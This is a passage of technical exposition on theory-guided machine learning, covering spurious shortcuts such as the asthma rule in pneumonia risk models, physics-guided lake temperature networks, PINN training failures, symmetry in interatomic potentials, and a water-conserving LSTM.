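Climate research fits the first premise well. Karpatne, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2017) point out in *Machine Learning for the Geosciences* that even a coarse map of the Earth's surface has more than 10,000 grid points, while adequate records cover only a small number of years. With 40 yearly observations and 10,000 unrelated variables, chance alone should give the best variable a correlation of more than 0.5 with the quantity being predicted.

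The third premise rests on a standard result in statistics. Suppose researchers could draw many training sets from the same source and fit a model to each. For any given input,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction of models trained on different training sets, and variance measures how much those models' predictions differ. Simple models tend to have high bias and low variance, and complex models the reverse. Karpatne and colleagues argue that known laws can reduce the variance of complex models "without likely affecting their bias".

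For example, suppose an effect has a true strength of 1, and estimates from different samples follow a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of the estimates are then negative. If theory rules out a negative effect, researchers can replace those estimates with 0. This lowers the variance from 1 to 0.75 and raises the bias from 0 to 0.08, so the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.76.

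But variance covers only how a model changes between samples from the same source. In Waterbirds, every large training sample would show the same link between birds and backgrounds, so a model's reliance on that link is not variance. The third premise therefore explains why theory should help against chance patterns. For patterns that come from confounding, selection or leakage, the benefit depends on which models the theory excludes.

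### The performance formula

Karpatne and colleagues sum up their goal in a formula:

performance ∝ accuracy + simplicity + consistency

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and consistency means agreement with scientific knowledge. The formula has no units or weights, so nobody can calculate with it as it stands. It is meant to show that developers, who usually choose models for accuracy and simplicity, should also choose them for consistency.

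The two-feature classifier shows why a third criterion, consistency, might matter. If the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, many pairs of weights are equally accurate. The simplest pair, if simplicity means a small sum of squared weights, is the maximum-margin solution of 1/17 and 4/17, which relies on the shortcut. Only consistency could be a reason to prefer weights of 1 and 0.

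### The heart-imaging example

Karpatne and colleagues illustrate the shortage of data with a method for imaging the heart's electrical activity from outside the body. The method estimates the activity at about 2,000 locations in the walls of the heart from the readings of about 100 electrodes on the torso. If each electrode records a weighted sum of the activity at all the locations, 100 readings give 100 equations for 2,000 unknowns. The activity could then change in at least 1,900 independent ways without changing any reading. A model that learned only from the data could easily arrive at a wrong pattern of activity that matches the readings.

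Physiologists' equations for how signals travel through the heart's muscle fibres predict the activity at one moment from the activity just before it. Suppose one electrode records the sum of the activity at two neighbouring locations and reads 10. The split could be 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If the signal was at the first location a moment ago and has not had time to reach the second, only 10 and 0 is possible.

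Researchers cited by Karpatne and colleagues used such equations as a prior, which makes some patterns of activity more probable than others before any readings are taken. Karpatne and colleagues call the results promising but give no figures. The method needs equations that fit the patient, since scar tissue can slow or block the signal.

### Two conditions for protection

A law can be true and still leave a shortcut in place. The table below applies different theories to the two-feature classifier, again with no exceptions in the training data. Each row gives the smallest weights that agree with the theory and give every training example an m of at least 1. (A positive m means a right answer.)

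| Theory | Core weight | Spurious weight | m when the spurious feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/17 | 4/17 | −15/17 |
| The core weight is not negative | 1/17 | 4/17 | −15/17 |
| The core weight is at least as large as the spurious weight | 1/5 | 1/5 | −3/5 |
| The core weight is at least five times the spurious weight | 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| The spurious feature has no effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
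| The core feature has no effect (false) | 0 | 1/4 | −1 |

The first condition for protection is that the theory contradicts the shortcut. The requirement that the core weight is not negative is true, but it changes nothing because the shortcut already satisfies it. The requirement in the third row excludes the original weights, but training can replace them with a weaker form of the same shortcut. The classifier survives a reversal only if its core weight is more than four times its spurious weight, so the theory has to rule out solutions below that ratio.

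Preventing a spurious pattern often takes specific knowledge. In one of Karpatne and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a material's elastic modulus, a measure of its stiffness, from its melting point and the energy of the bonds between its atoms. A common method that keeps only a few variables may choose the melting point and drop the bond energy, although bond energy directly affects stiffness. Knowing this would help a researcher correct the choice. A general law such as the conservation of energy probably would not help, because a model could satisfy it with either variable.

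Developers must also be able to express what they know in terms of the model's inputs. Doctors know that the metal token on an X-ray has no bearing on pneumonia. But a network's inputs are pixels, so developers have no single weight for the token that they could set to 0.

The second condition is that the theory is right where the model will be used. In the last row, the false theory makes the classifier rely entirely on the spurious feature. The classifier still gets every training example right, so testing it on held-out data from the same source would not expose the mistake.

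A wrong theory can reduce variance even more than a right one, so stable results are not evidence that the theory is correct. Suppose the effect in the earlier example had a true strength of −1, and researchers still replaced every negative estimate with 0. The variance would fall from 1 to 0.07, but the expected squared error would rise from 1 to 1.24. More data would normally bring the error towards 0, but with this rule the error would never fall below 1.

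Karpatne and colleagues recognise that theory can be incomplete. Hydrologists, for instance, understand groundwater flow so poorly that their process models need many adjustable parameters and predict it badly. Karpatne and colleagues suggest treating weak theory as a preference that the data can override.

A preference does less damage if the theory is wrong, but a spurious pattern can override it too. Suppose training penalises the square of each weight, with a heavier penalty on the spurious weight. In the two-feature example, the classifier survives a reversal only if the penalty on the spurious weight is more than 16 times the penalty on the core weight.

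### Readable models and the asthma rule

Karpatne and colleagues also write that an interpretable model, one whose workings people can read and understand, has a better chance of avoiding spurious patterns if it rests on theories that explain its results. A case from medicine tests the part of this claim about interpretability.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

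The researchers asked the doctors on the project about this rule. As AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought that the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died:

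asthma → intensive care → survival

A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could send people with asthma home, denying them the care that had kept earlier patients alive. A held-out test would not have revealed the danger, because the patients with asthma in the test data had also received that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They could have repaired it, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it had a single weight for asthma, which they could correct by hand.

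Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a more flexible readable model:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Log-odds is another name for the logit. Each f_j graphs how one feature changes the risk, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of features. The model had 46 single-feature graphs and 10 for pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of random forests, which are hard to interpret. At least on this dataset, the interpretable model was no less accurate.

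The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these two patterns have the same cause, because such patients may get earlier and more intensive care. The 1990s team had not recognised either pattern, although it too had worked with readable models.

The case supports a narrower claim than the one Karpatne and colleagues make. None of these models had medical theory built in, and they learned the pattern even though they were readable. Their readability let people see the pattern, which doctors could then explain using their medical knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed, so a spurious pattern that matched their expectations might have gone unnoticed.

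Correcting a readable model also requires knowledge that the data don't contain. If nearly all the patients with asthma received intensive care, the records cannot show how many would have died without it. Setting asthma's weight to 0 treats it as harmless, which the doctors did not believe. Removing the feature and retraining might only move the effect to a related one, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing other features can change a feature's graph, and that their models show correlations, not causes.

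Larger models are also harder to check by reading them. Caruana and colleagues' model for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, and they explained its predictions for three patients instead of going through all of it. Reading a model also depends on having features that experts understand, since a doctor can question a feature called "asthma" but not the weight on a single pixel.

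Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used, as with any spurious feature. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the uncorrected model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, and asthma does predict that.

### The dispute over theory and big data

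Karpatne and colleagues were also responding to the much bolder view of Anderson (2008), who argued in *The End of Theory* that companies with vast amounts of data, such as Google, no longer needed models. Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, extended the claim to science. With enough data, he wrote, "Correlation is enough", and researchers could let algorithms find patterns without first forming hypotheses. Google Flu Trends later became a standard counterexample.

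Sutton (2019) argues differently in *The Bitter Lesson*. Drawing on 70 years of research in artificial intelligence, he holds that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, by a large margin. Built-in knowledge can help during a typical research project, but much more computing power becomes available over a slightly longer period. Sutton advises researchers to build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetries, rather than simple versions of those ideas.

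Sutton's lesson and Karpatne and colleagues' argument can both be right, because Sutton describes fields that were limited by computing power rather than by data. More computing power does not add winters to the climate record or show what would have happened to pneumonia patients with asthma under ordinary care. His lesson is most relevant where researchers can also collect or generate more representative data.

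In *Big data need big theory too*, Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) defend the use of theory in biology and medicine. They argue that machine learning only fits curves to existing data, so it can work between known cases but not beyond them. The drug-design models that kept ligands in binding sites that researchers had destroyed fit this description. Coveney and colleagues also compare some problems to a golf course, where a random sample of heights would probably miss the holes. Physicists needed enormous amounts of data to find the Higgs boson, but they knew from theory what to look for.

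These examples show that theory can make data more useful. They don't show that every learned model fails outside its training data, which would need to be tested experimentally. A process model can fail there too, if its equations leave out something that matters under the new conditions.

### How much data it takes to find a similar past

Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, give a mathematical argument for building on established theory. They consider the simplest way to forecast from data alone, the method of analogues. A forecaster searches the record for a past state close to the present one and predicts that what followed it will happen again. For example, a forecaster could predict tomorrow's weather by finding a past day like today and looking up the weather on the day after it.

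Suppose D numbers describe the state, and a match must agree in each of them to within a fraction ε of its range. If the states spread fairly evenly, the probability that a randomly chosen past state matches is about ε^D. By a theorem known as Kac's lemma, the average wait for a match is inversely proportional to that probability:

past states needed ≈ (1/ε)^D

At 5% precision, ε is 1/20, so each additional dimension multiplies the required record by 20. The last column assumes hourly observations of a system that changes noticeably within an hour. A slower system would need a longer record.

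| Dimensions | Past states needed | Length of record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 11 months |
| 4 | 160,000 | 18 years |
| 6 | 64 million | 7,300 years |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 146,000 years |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 1.2 billion years |

The relevant D can be smaller than the number of measured variables, because a system may settle into a limited set of states. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani (2024), in *Prediction and Inference*, estimate that D is about 3 or 4 for tides, which people have predicted well from past records since the 19th century, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for the atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried the method on old weather charts in the 1960s and found no close enough matches.

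Theory can reduce the number of dimensions. If an established law implies that only three of ten variables affect the outcome, the forecaster needs 8,000 past states instead of 10 trillion. But if the law is wrong about which three matter, the matching states will differ in variables that affect the outcome.

The calculation applies to a forecaster who assumes little more than that similar states have similar futures. Other assumptions can also reduce the data required. If the outcome is a weighted sum of ten variables plus a constant, 11 suitable examples without noise are enough to find the weights. A weather model can be built on the assumption that air responds mainly to the air around it. It can then learn from every part of the map, even if the whole atmosphere never repeats itself. Learned weather models have since become competitive with conventional ones. Hosni and Vulpiani's argument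 therefore shows that a forecaster needs some assumptions, but not that these must come from established theory.

Hosni and Vulpiani don't recommend theory alone either. In the early 20th century, Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate a six-hour weather forecast from the laws of physics, and it failed badly. They explain that his equations were correct but too detailed, because the equations included fast waves that don't matter for the weather. Decades later, Jule Charney and John von Neumann got better results with simplified equations that left those waves out.

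The excess detail in Richardson's forecast was in his equations, not his data. The episode is therefore better evidence that a theory can be true and still be the wrong one to build on. Hosni and Vulpiani instead take it as evidence that more data can make forecasts worse. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, also propose combining large datasets with theory.

### What each side would accept as evidence

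Anderson considers a useful prediction enough, even if no one can explain it. Sutton's claim is about progress over time, so the evidence against it would be a field where built-in knowledge keeps its advantage as computing power grows. An advantage today would not be enough to refute it.

In addition to accuracy, Coveney and colleagues want a mathematical model with precise links to measurements, whose quantitative predictions agree with later observations in a rigorous statistical test. Coveney once used neural networks to predict how quickly cement slurries thicken, and the method became a commercial product. He and his colleagues still consider it a limited success because it revealed nothing about the mechanism and so could not help anyone design new materials. Anderson could cite the same product to support his view, since it was useful without explaining the mechanism.

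Karpatne and colleagues also want scientific understanding, and they would not build further science on a black box even if it were somewhat more accurate. Hosni and Vulpiani accept that past records can be enough to forecast a system with few dimensions, such as tides. A reliable forecast of a system with many dimensions made without any theory would count against their argument. It may be hard to agree on whether a forecast used no theory, because a model's designers can build in assumptions without calling them theory.

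Accurate predictions of new observations don't show that a model is free of spurious patterns. Google Flu Trends predicted new observations accurately before it failed. To test whether theory prevents models from learning shortcuts, researchers have to compare data-only and theory-grounded models on data where an association from the training data has weakened or reversed.

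## Putting theory into the training objective

The simplest way to build a law into a learned model is to add a penalty for breaking it. Training then minimises

total loss = prediction error + λ × violation of the law

where λ sets how much the law counts relative to the data. Gradient descent then corrects predictions that break the law as well as predictions that miss a measurement. The violation depends only on the model's inputs and predictions, so developers can calculate it for examples whose right answer nobody has measured.

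### Density in a lake

*Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) applies such a penalty to a model that predicts the temperature of lake water, which affects fish and algal blooms. The model's inputs are the weather, the depth and the day of the year.

Denser water sinks, so water at any depth must be at least as dense as the water above it. The density of fresh water in kg/m³ depends on its temperature T in °C:

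ρ(T) = 1000 × (1 − (T + 288.9414) × (T − 3.9863)² ÷ (508929.2 × (T + 68.12963)))

Water is densest at about 4 °C. In summer the cold water therefore lies at the bottom, but in winter water at 1 °C can float on water at 4 °C. The penalty is the average, over all dates and all pairs of neighbouring depths, of

max(0, ρ(predicted upper temperature) − ρ(predicted lower temperature))

Suppose the model predicts 20 °C at one depth and 22 °C half a metre below. The densities are about 998.23 and 997.80 kg/m³, a violation of about 0.43 kg/m³. Warmer water is lighter at these temperatures, so training raises the upper prediction and lowers the deeper one until the violation disappears. Predicting 21 °C at both depths would remove it, but so would predicting 15 °C at both. The penalty rules out impossible temperature profiles, but measurements are still needed to determine which of the possible ones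 is right.

The researchers tested this on two lakes, Mille Lacs in Minnesota and Mendota in Wisconsin. For each lake they trained on 3,000 measurements from the early and late years of the record and tested on the years between. They calculated the penalty at dates and depths without measurements, about 300,000 for Mille Lacs and 660,000 for Mendota.

They also used a process model, the General Lake Model (GLM), which calculates a lake's temperatures from the heat entering and leaving it and the mixing of its layers. One network received GLM's predictions as an extra input, and another received them and was also trained with the penalty. Errors are given as root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors.

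| Model | Error, Mille Lacs | Error, Mendota | Days with a violation, Mille Lacs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 1.69 °C | 2.77 °C | almost none |
| Data-only network | 1.18 °C | 2.07 °C | about 73% |
| Network with GLM's predictions | below 1.18 °C | 1.93 °C | about 72% |
| Network with GLM's predictions and the penalty | 0.73 °C | 1.79 °C | almost none |

On Mendota, GLM's predictions and the penalty each lowered the error by 0.14 °C. The effect on physical consistency was much larger. On one October day in Mille Lacs, the network without the penalty came close to all three available measurements but predicted that the water below 6 metres became less dense with depth. There were no measurements at those depths to correct it. The share of days with violations includes days when the violation was tiny, so it does not show how far off the profiles were.

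The network with the penalty still had the lowest error when trained on 1,250 or 1,500 measurements from Mille Lacs. When trained on 800, it had about the same error as the network without the penalty, so the penalty did not become more useful as data became scarcer.

A model can be consistent with physics and still rely on a spurious pattern, although Karpatne and colleagues write that the trained model "is consistent with our knowledge of physics and thus is not spurious". For example, a model that ignored the weather and gave a typical profile for each day of the year would satisfy the density rule but be wrong in an unusually warm spring. The rule cannot remove this shortcut because the shortcut does not violate it. The experiment could not show whether the model relied on such a shortcut, because the test years came from the same lake and lay between the training years.

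### Energy balance and simulated data

In *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020) used conservation of energy, which does tie the water to the weather. The heat stored in a lake must change by the difference between the heat coming in and the heat going out. A model that repeated a typical temperature profile every year would break this law in a warm spring, when more heat enters the lake than that profile accounts for.

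Their penalty is the average, over ice-free days, of

max(0, |ΔU − (F_in − F_out)| − 24)

ΔU is the predicted change in stored heat, F_in and F_out are the incoming and outgoing heat, and all three are in watts per square metre. The threshold of 24 is the largest daily imbalance in GLM's output. It allows for measurement errors and minor processes that the formula omits.

The penalty's weight, λ, was 0.01. An imbalance of 50 watts per square metre every day would make the penalty 26 and add 0.26 to the total loss, the same as 0.26 °C of prediction error. Training would therefore keep that imbalance if removing it raised the prediction error by more than 0.26 °C. A penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them, and the trained network still had a larger energy imbalance than GLM. *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty* (2019) puts the physics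 of lakes into the network's structure instead.

Jia and colleagues also used theory to pretrain the network. They ran GLM with default settings to simulate temperatures for every day and depth, pretrained the network on these simulations, and then trained it on real measurements from Mendota. The table gives test errors in °C for different numbers of real measurements, averaged over repeated random selections.

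| Model | 16 | about 160 | about 1,600 | 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, calibrated on the same data | 2.62 | 2.42 | 2.32 | 1.84 |
| Data-only network | 4.62 | 2.31 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Network with the energy penalty | 4.11 | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Network with the penalty and pretraining | 2.06 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

With 16 measurements, the penalty lowered the error by 0.51 °C and pretraining lowered it by another 2.05 °C. Without pretraining, the network with the penalty was much worse than GLM. With all 8,037 measurements, the penalty lowered the error by 0.02 °C, which was less than the usual variation between runs. Most of the benefit of theory in this study therefore came from the simulated examples used in pretraining, even though the simulations had an error of 2.95 °C.

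*Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature* (2019) combined the same methods in a larger study and reports results for 68 lakes. The median error was 1.65 °C for the network with the energy penalty and pretraining, 1.78 °C for a data-only network and 2.03 °C for a process model. In a few lakes, one of the two simpler models was more accurate.

The study also tested the models with sparse training data and on conditions outside the training range. On the two lakes it examined in detail, the theory-guided network outperformed both of the other models only when the simulated data varied more than the measurements from the training period, so the energy penalty alone was evidently not enough. A plausible reason is that varied simulations include examples missing from the measurements, such as hotter summers, and so weaken associations that held only in the training years.

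### Physics-informed neural networks

Many physical laws take the form of differential equations, which relate a quantity's rates of change in time and space. The training objective of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) includes a penalty for departing from such an equation at chosen points. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis popularized the method in 2019.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, used a simple case, a wave that travels around a ring at speed β without changing shape. If u(x, t) is the wave's height at position x and time t, the equation is

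∂u/∂t + β × ∂u/∂x = 0

A wave that starts as sin(x) then has the exact solution sin(x − βt). The network takes x and t and returns an estimate û. Its loss is the sum of three parts:

- average of (û(x, 0) − sin(x))², over points at the start
- λ × average of (∂û/∂t + β × ∂û/∂x)², over random points in space and time
- average of (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))², which makes the two ends of the ring meet

Software can calculate the derivatives from the network's formula. Training therefore requires no measurements after the starting time, because the equation determines the rest.

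### When training fails to find the solution

This equation is exactly right and easy to solve by hand, but ordinary PINN training failed on it when the wave moved fast. At speeds of 20, 30 and 40, the network's error was 75%, 90% and 96% of the size of the true solution, compared with 100% for predicting zero everywhere.

A short calculation shows how the penalty can mislead training. Here are three possible predictions at a speed of 30, all of which make the ends of the ring meet:

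| Prediction | Misfit at the start | Misfit to the equation | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moving wave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave that never moves | 0 | 450 | 450 | 0.45 |
| Zero everywhere | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With λ at 1, a network that has learned the starting wave but not its motion can greatly reduce its loss by flattening the wave. With λ at 0.001, the motionless wave has a lower loss than the flattened one. The correct solution has the lowest loss in both cases, but training moves in small steps and may not reach it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that changing λ altered the error but did not solve the problem. They also mapped the loss surface around the trained networks, which was smooth at a speed of 1 and became increasingly irregular at higher speeds, and concluded that training got stuck.

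They tried two remedies without changing the network's design. One was to train at a low speed first and raise it gradually, starting each stage from the weights of the last:

| Speed | Error, ordinary training | Error, gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

The other remedy was to solve the equation over a short stretch of time and use the solution at the end as the starting point for the next stretch. In one case, for a substance that reacts and spreads, this lowered the error from 93.5% to 2.4%. These results show that the networks were large enough to represent the solutions, so the problem was in the training.

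Later work added other remedies. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) found that equations with high-order derivatives amplify the noise in an untrained network's predictions, which disturbs early training. It treats the known conditions as constraints in the optimisation and reports errors several orders of magnitude lower than existing PINNs on standard problems. *A Critical Review of Physics-Informed Machine Learning Applications in Subsurface Energy Systems* (2023) matches remedies to types of problem, such as training in time order when conditions change quickly, so users need some idea of what has gone wrong before they can choose one.

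In 2025 researchers still disagreed about the cause. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that the failed network is in the right valley of the loss but training stops too early, rather than getting trapped in a separate valley away from the true solution. It links the early stop to arithmetic precision. Neural networks usually calculate with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, while the 64-bit numbers of the title hold about 16. Rounding to fewer digits can presumably hide small improvements and make training look finished.

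In the typical failure the same work describes, the model's solution almost satisfies the equation but is far from the true solution. A low penalty therefore does not prove that training succeeded. Krishnapriyan and colleagues could recognise the failures because they had exact solutions for comparison, but in a new problem users would need measurements or a conventional numerical solution instead.

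### When the equation is wrong

If the penalty contains the wrong law, even perfect training cannot help. The lake formula, for example, assumes fresh water. In a lake with a salty bottom layer, water at 22 °C can stay below water at 20 °C, because less than a gram of extra salt per litre offsets the 0.43 kg/m³ difference in density. The penalty would push correct predictions away from the truth.

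More data does not cure this if λ stays fixed. Suppose the law holds that two temperatures are equal, while they really differ by 2 °C. With plenty of measurements, a model that predicts a difference f minimises

(f − 2)² + λ × f²

The best choice is f = 2 ÷ (1 + λ). If λ is 1, the model predicts a difference of 1 °C no matter how many measurements it has. If λ is 0.01, it predicts 1.98 °C. For the same reason, Jia and colleagues warn against a very large weight on their energy penalty, because their formula leaves out some minor ways in which a lake gains or loses heat.

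### How much data a correct law saves

Developers can reduce the harm from a wrong law by lowering the penalty's weight as the data grow. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, worked out what a penalty can gain under such a scheme. They study models that minimise

average squared error + λ × roughness + μ × violation of the law

where roughness measures how sharply the predictions vary. Their worked example uses the simplest possible differential equation, df/dx = 0, which makes the answer the same for every input. They proved that with n examples, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected squared error is at most about

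V × n^(−2/3) + C × n^(−1)

V measures how far the true relationship departs from the law, and C does not depend on n. If the law is exactly right, V is 0 and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many examples cut it to a tenth. If the law is wrong, cutting the error to a tenth eventually takes about 32 times as many examples. A hundredfold improvement takes 100 times as many examples if the law is right and eventually about 1,000 times as many if it is wrong. A nearly correct law still helps, because V is small, but the saving no longer grows with n.

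In a simulation where the number of examples, n, ranged from 10 to 10,000, the error shrank in proportion to n^(−1.02) when the true relationship was constant and n^(−0.77) when it was slightly V-shaped. Both rates are at least as fast as the theorem guarantees.

The saving is so large because this law leaves only one number to learn, whereas most laws leave more. *Physics-informed kernel learning* (2024) cites a result by other researchers for a class of two-dimensional equations that describe steady states, such as the final temperatures across a heated plate. For these equations, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/5) instead of n^(−2/3), so cutting the error tenfold takes about 18 times as many examples instead of 32.

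In the general framework of Doumèche and colleagues, the theorem also requires that the equation is linear, the true relationship is smooth enough, and the noise does not produce extreme values too often. It assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss, which may not happen with PINNs. For PINNs with extra penalties and linear equations, *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) gives a guaranteed rate of only n^(−1/2), at which a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many examples. It notes that this rate is not the best possible, so PINNs may do better than the guarantee.

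For spurious patterns, the theorem's most important condition is that error is measured on new inputs from the same source as the training data. The theorem therefore supports the claim that theory reduces errors due to chance, but it gives no guarantee under a distribution shift. The best value of μ depends on V, which developers do not know, so Doumèche and colleagues suggest choosing μ by cross-validation, comparing different values on held-out data. If a shortcut works well in those data but contradicts the law, the comparison will favour a small μ and the shortcut will survive.

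## Putting theory into the structure of the model

A penalty in the training objective still lets a model break a law when doing so fits the data better. Developers can prevent this by designing the model to obey the law whatever its parameters are. They can also use equations from the theory for part of the calculation.

### Symmetry

Chemists use neural networks called interatomic potentials to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. The training examples usually come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are much slower than a network. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces rotate with the molecule. If the force on one atom is (3, 0, 0), then rotating the molecule a quarter turn counterclockwise around the z-axis must change that force to (0, 3, 0).

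A model f is equivariant if its output always rotates with its input in this way:

f(g · x) = g · f(x), for every input x and every rotation g

When rotation should leave the output unchanged, as with energy, the property is called invariance. A simple way to guarantee it is to give the network only the distances between atoms, because rotation doesn't change them. More elaborate networks also pass directions from layer to layer and use only operations that preserve equivariance.

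This kind of theory can rule out a shortcut completely. Suppose most stable molecules in a dataset happened to lie along the x-axis and most unstable ones along the y-axis. An ordinary network could learn to predict stability from orientation, but a rotation-invariant network can't, because its prediction is the same for every orientation. It could still rely on a spurious feature that rotation doesn't affect, such as the number of atoms.

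### Symmetry with more data and computing power

Developers can also teach an ordinary network the symmetry by training it on randomly rotated copies of the examples, which is called data augmentation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether building the symmetry in is still worthwhile when data and computing power are plentiful. The study compared an ordinary transformer, a common general-purpose design, with an equivariant transformer. It trained both on simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding, to predict where the objects would be a moment later.

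With few distinct training examples, the equivariant network did much better. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network went through the data thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, augmentation made no difference, and the researchers fitted these formulas for the lowest test error at a computing budget of C operations:

- ordinary transformer: 1.03 ÷ C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 ÷ C^0.236

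By these formulas, the ordinary transformer's error is 2.3 times the equivariant transformer's at the smallest budget tested (10^16 operations) and 1.8 times at the largest (10^19). The exponents are uncertain enough that the ratio may be constant. Comparing the models by operations rather than training time also favours the equivariant transformer, because its software used the hardware less efficiently. Two models with the same operation count could differ up to tenfold in training time.

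For atoms, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with computing power. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and found that the error shrinks in proportion to C^(−γ), with a different γ for each:

| Network | γ | Reduction in error from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
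| Equivariant, uses simple directions | 0.173 | 33% |
| Uses distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| Equivariant, uses more detailed directional information | 0.403 | 60% |

They also added a symmetry penalty to the first network's training objective. Each training example then took about six times as much computation, and γ did not change, so in this case the penalty was no substitute for built-in symmetry. However, they tried only one form of penalty, and the four networks differ in more than their symmetry. For example, the third can combine information from four atoms at once.

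Other evidence is less favourable to built-in symmetry. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that potentials without built-in rotation symmetry can match the accuracy of equivariant ones when trained on large datasets. They needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, which largely made up for this.

Such a network can reach similar accuracy without learning the symmetry exactly. On an equivariance check in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), potentials with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98, while three families without it scored near 0. Whether that matters depends on how people use the model. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) reports that violations of rotation symmetry have little effect on simulated properties or are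 easy to control, but that violations of energy conservation are much harder to deal with.

### Forces that conserve energy

The force on an atom follows from the energy V of the whole group:

force = −∂V/∂r

where r is the atom's position. Some potentials predict V and calculate the forces from this formula. If the atoms move around and return to where they started, the work done by these forces adds up to zero, so the atoms gain no energy from the trip. Other potentials predict the forces directly, which makes them two to three times as fast. But their forces need not correspond to any energy, and the atoms can then gain energy on every round trip.

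Bigi and colleagues trained the same kind of network both ways on data about liquid water. The average force error on test data was 19.4 meV/Å (a unit of force at the atomic scale) for the version that conserves energy and 24.8 for the direct version. The difference seems moderate, but when they simulated water with no heat coming in or going out, the direct version heated it by about 7 degrees every trillionth of a second. ORB, a general-purpose potential that wasn't trained on this dataset, heated it ten times as fast.

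The errors are small at each step but accumulate over the many steps of a simulation. A thermostat, which adjusts the speeds of the simulated atoms, can stop the heating but causes other errors. One thermostat that acted strongly on each atom slowed the movement of molecules through the water about fivefold. Another acted only on the total energy of motion and kept the average temperature almost exactly right, but left the oxygen atoms 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold.

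Bigi and colleagues recommend a network that predicts both direct forces, which are faster to compute, and energy-conserving forces. In their water simulations, they used the direct forces for most steps and corrected them with the energy-conserving forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation, and the simulation took only about 20% longer than one with direct forces alone.

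A test on separate examples can miss this kind of fault because it checks each prediction on its own, whereas in a simulation each prediction affects the next. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* likewise reports that direct-force models with equal or better test accuracy often do worse in practical calculations.

### A network that conserves water

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. Hydrologists use LSTMs to predict a river's flow from weather records. An ordinary LSTM does not enforce a water balance, so it could predict that more water leaves an area than ever entered it.

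Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, redesigned the network so that its memory cells hold amounts of water. At each step it calculates

- m = R × c + i × x
- outflow = o × m
- new c = (1 − o) × m

Here c lists the water in each cell, x is the new rain or snow, and m is the water in each cell before any flows out. The shares i, which add up to 1, divide the new water among the cells. The matrix R moves stored water between cells without changing the total, because each of its columns adds up to 1. Each cell then releases a fraction o (between 0 and 1) of its water. The network learns to compute i, R and o from temperature, sunlight, the properties of the area and the water already stored.

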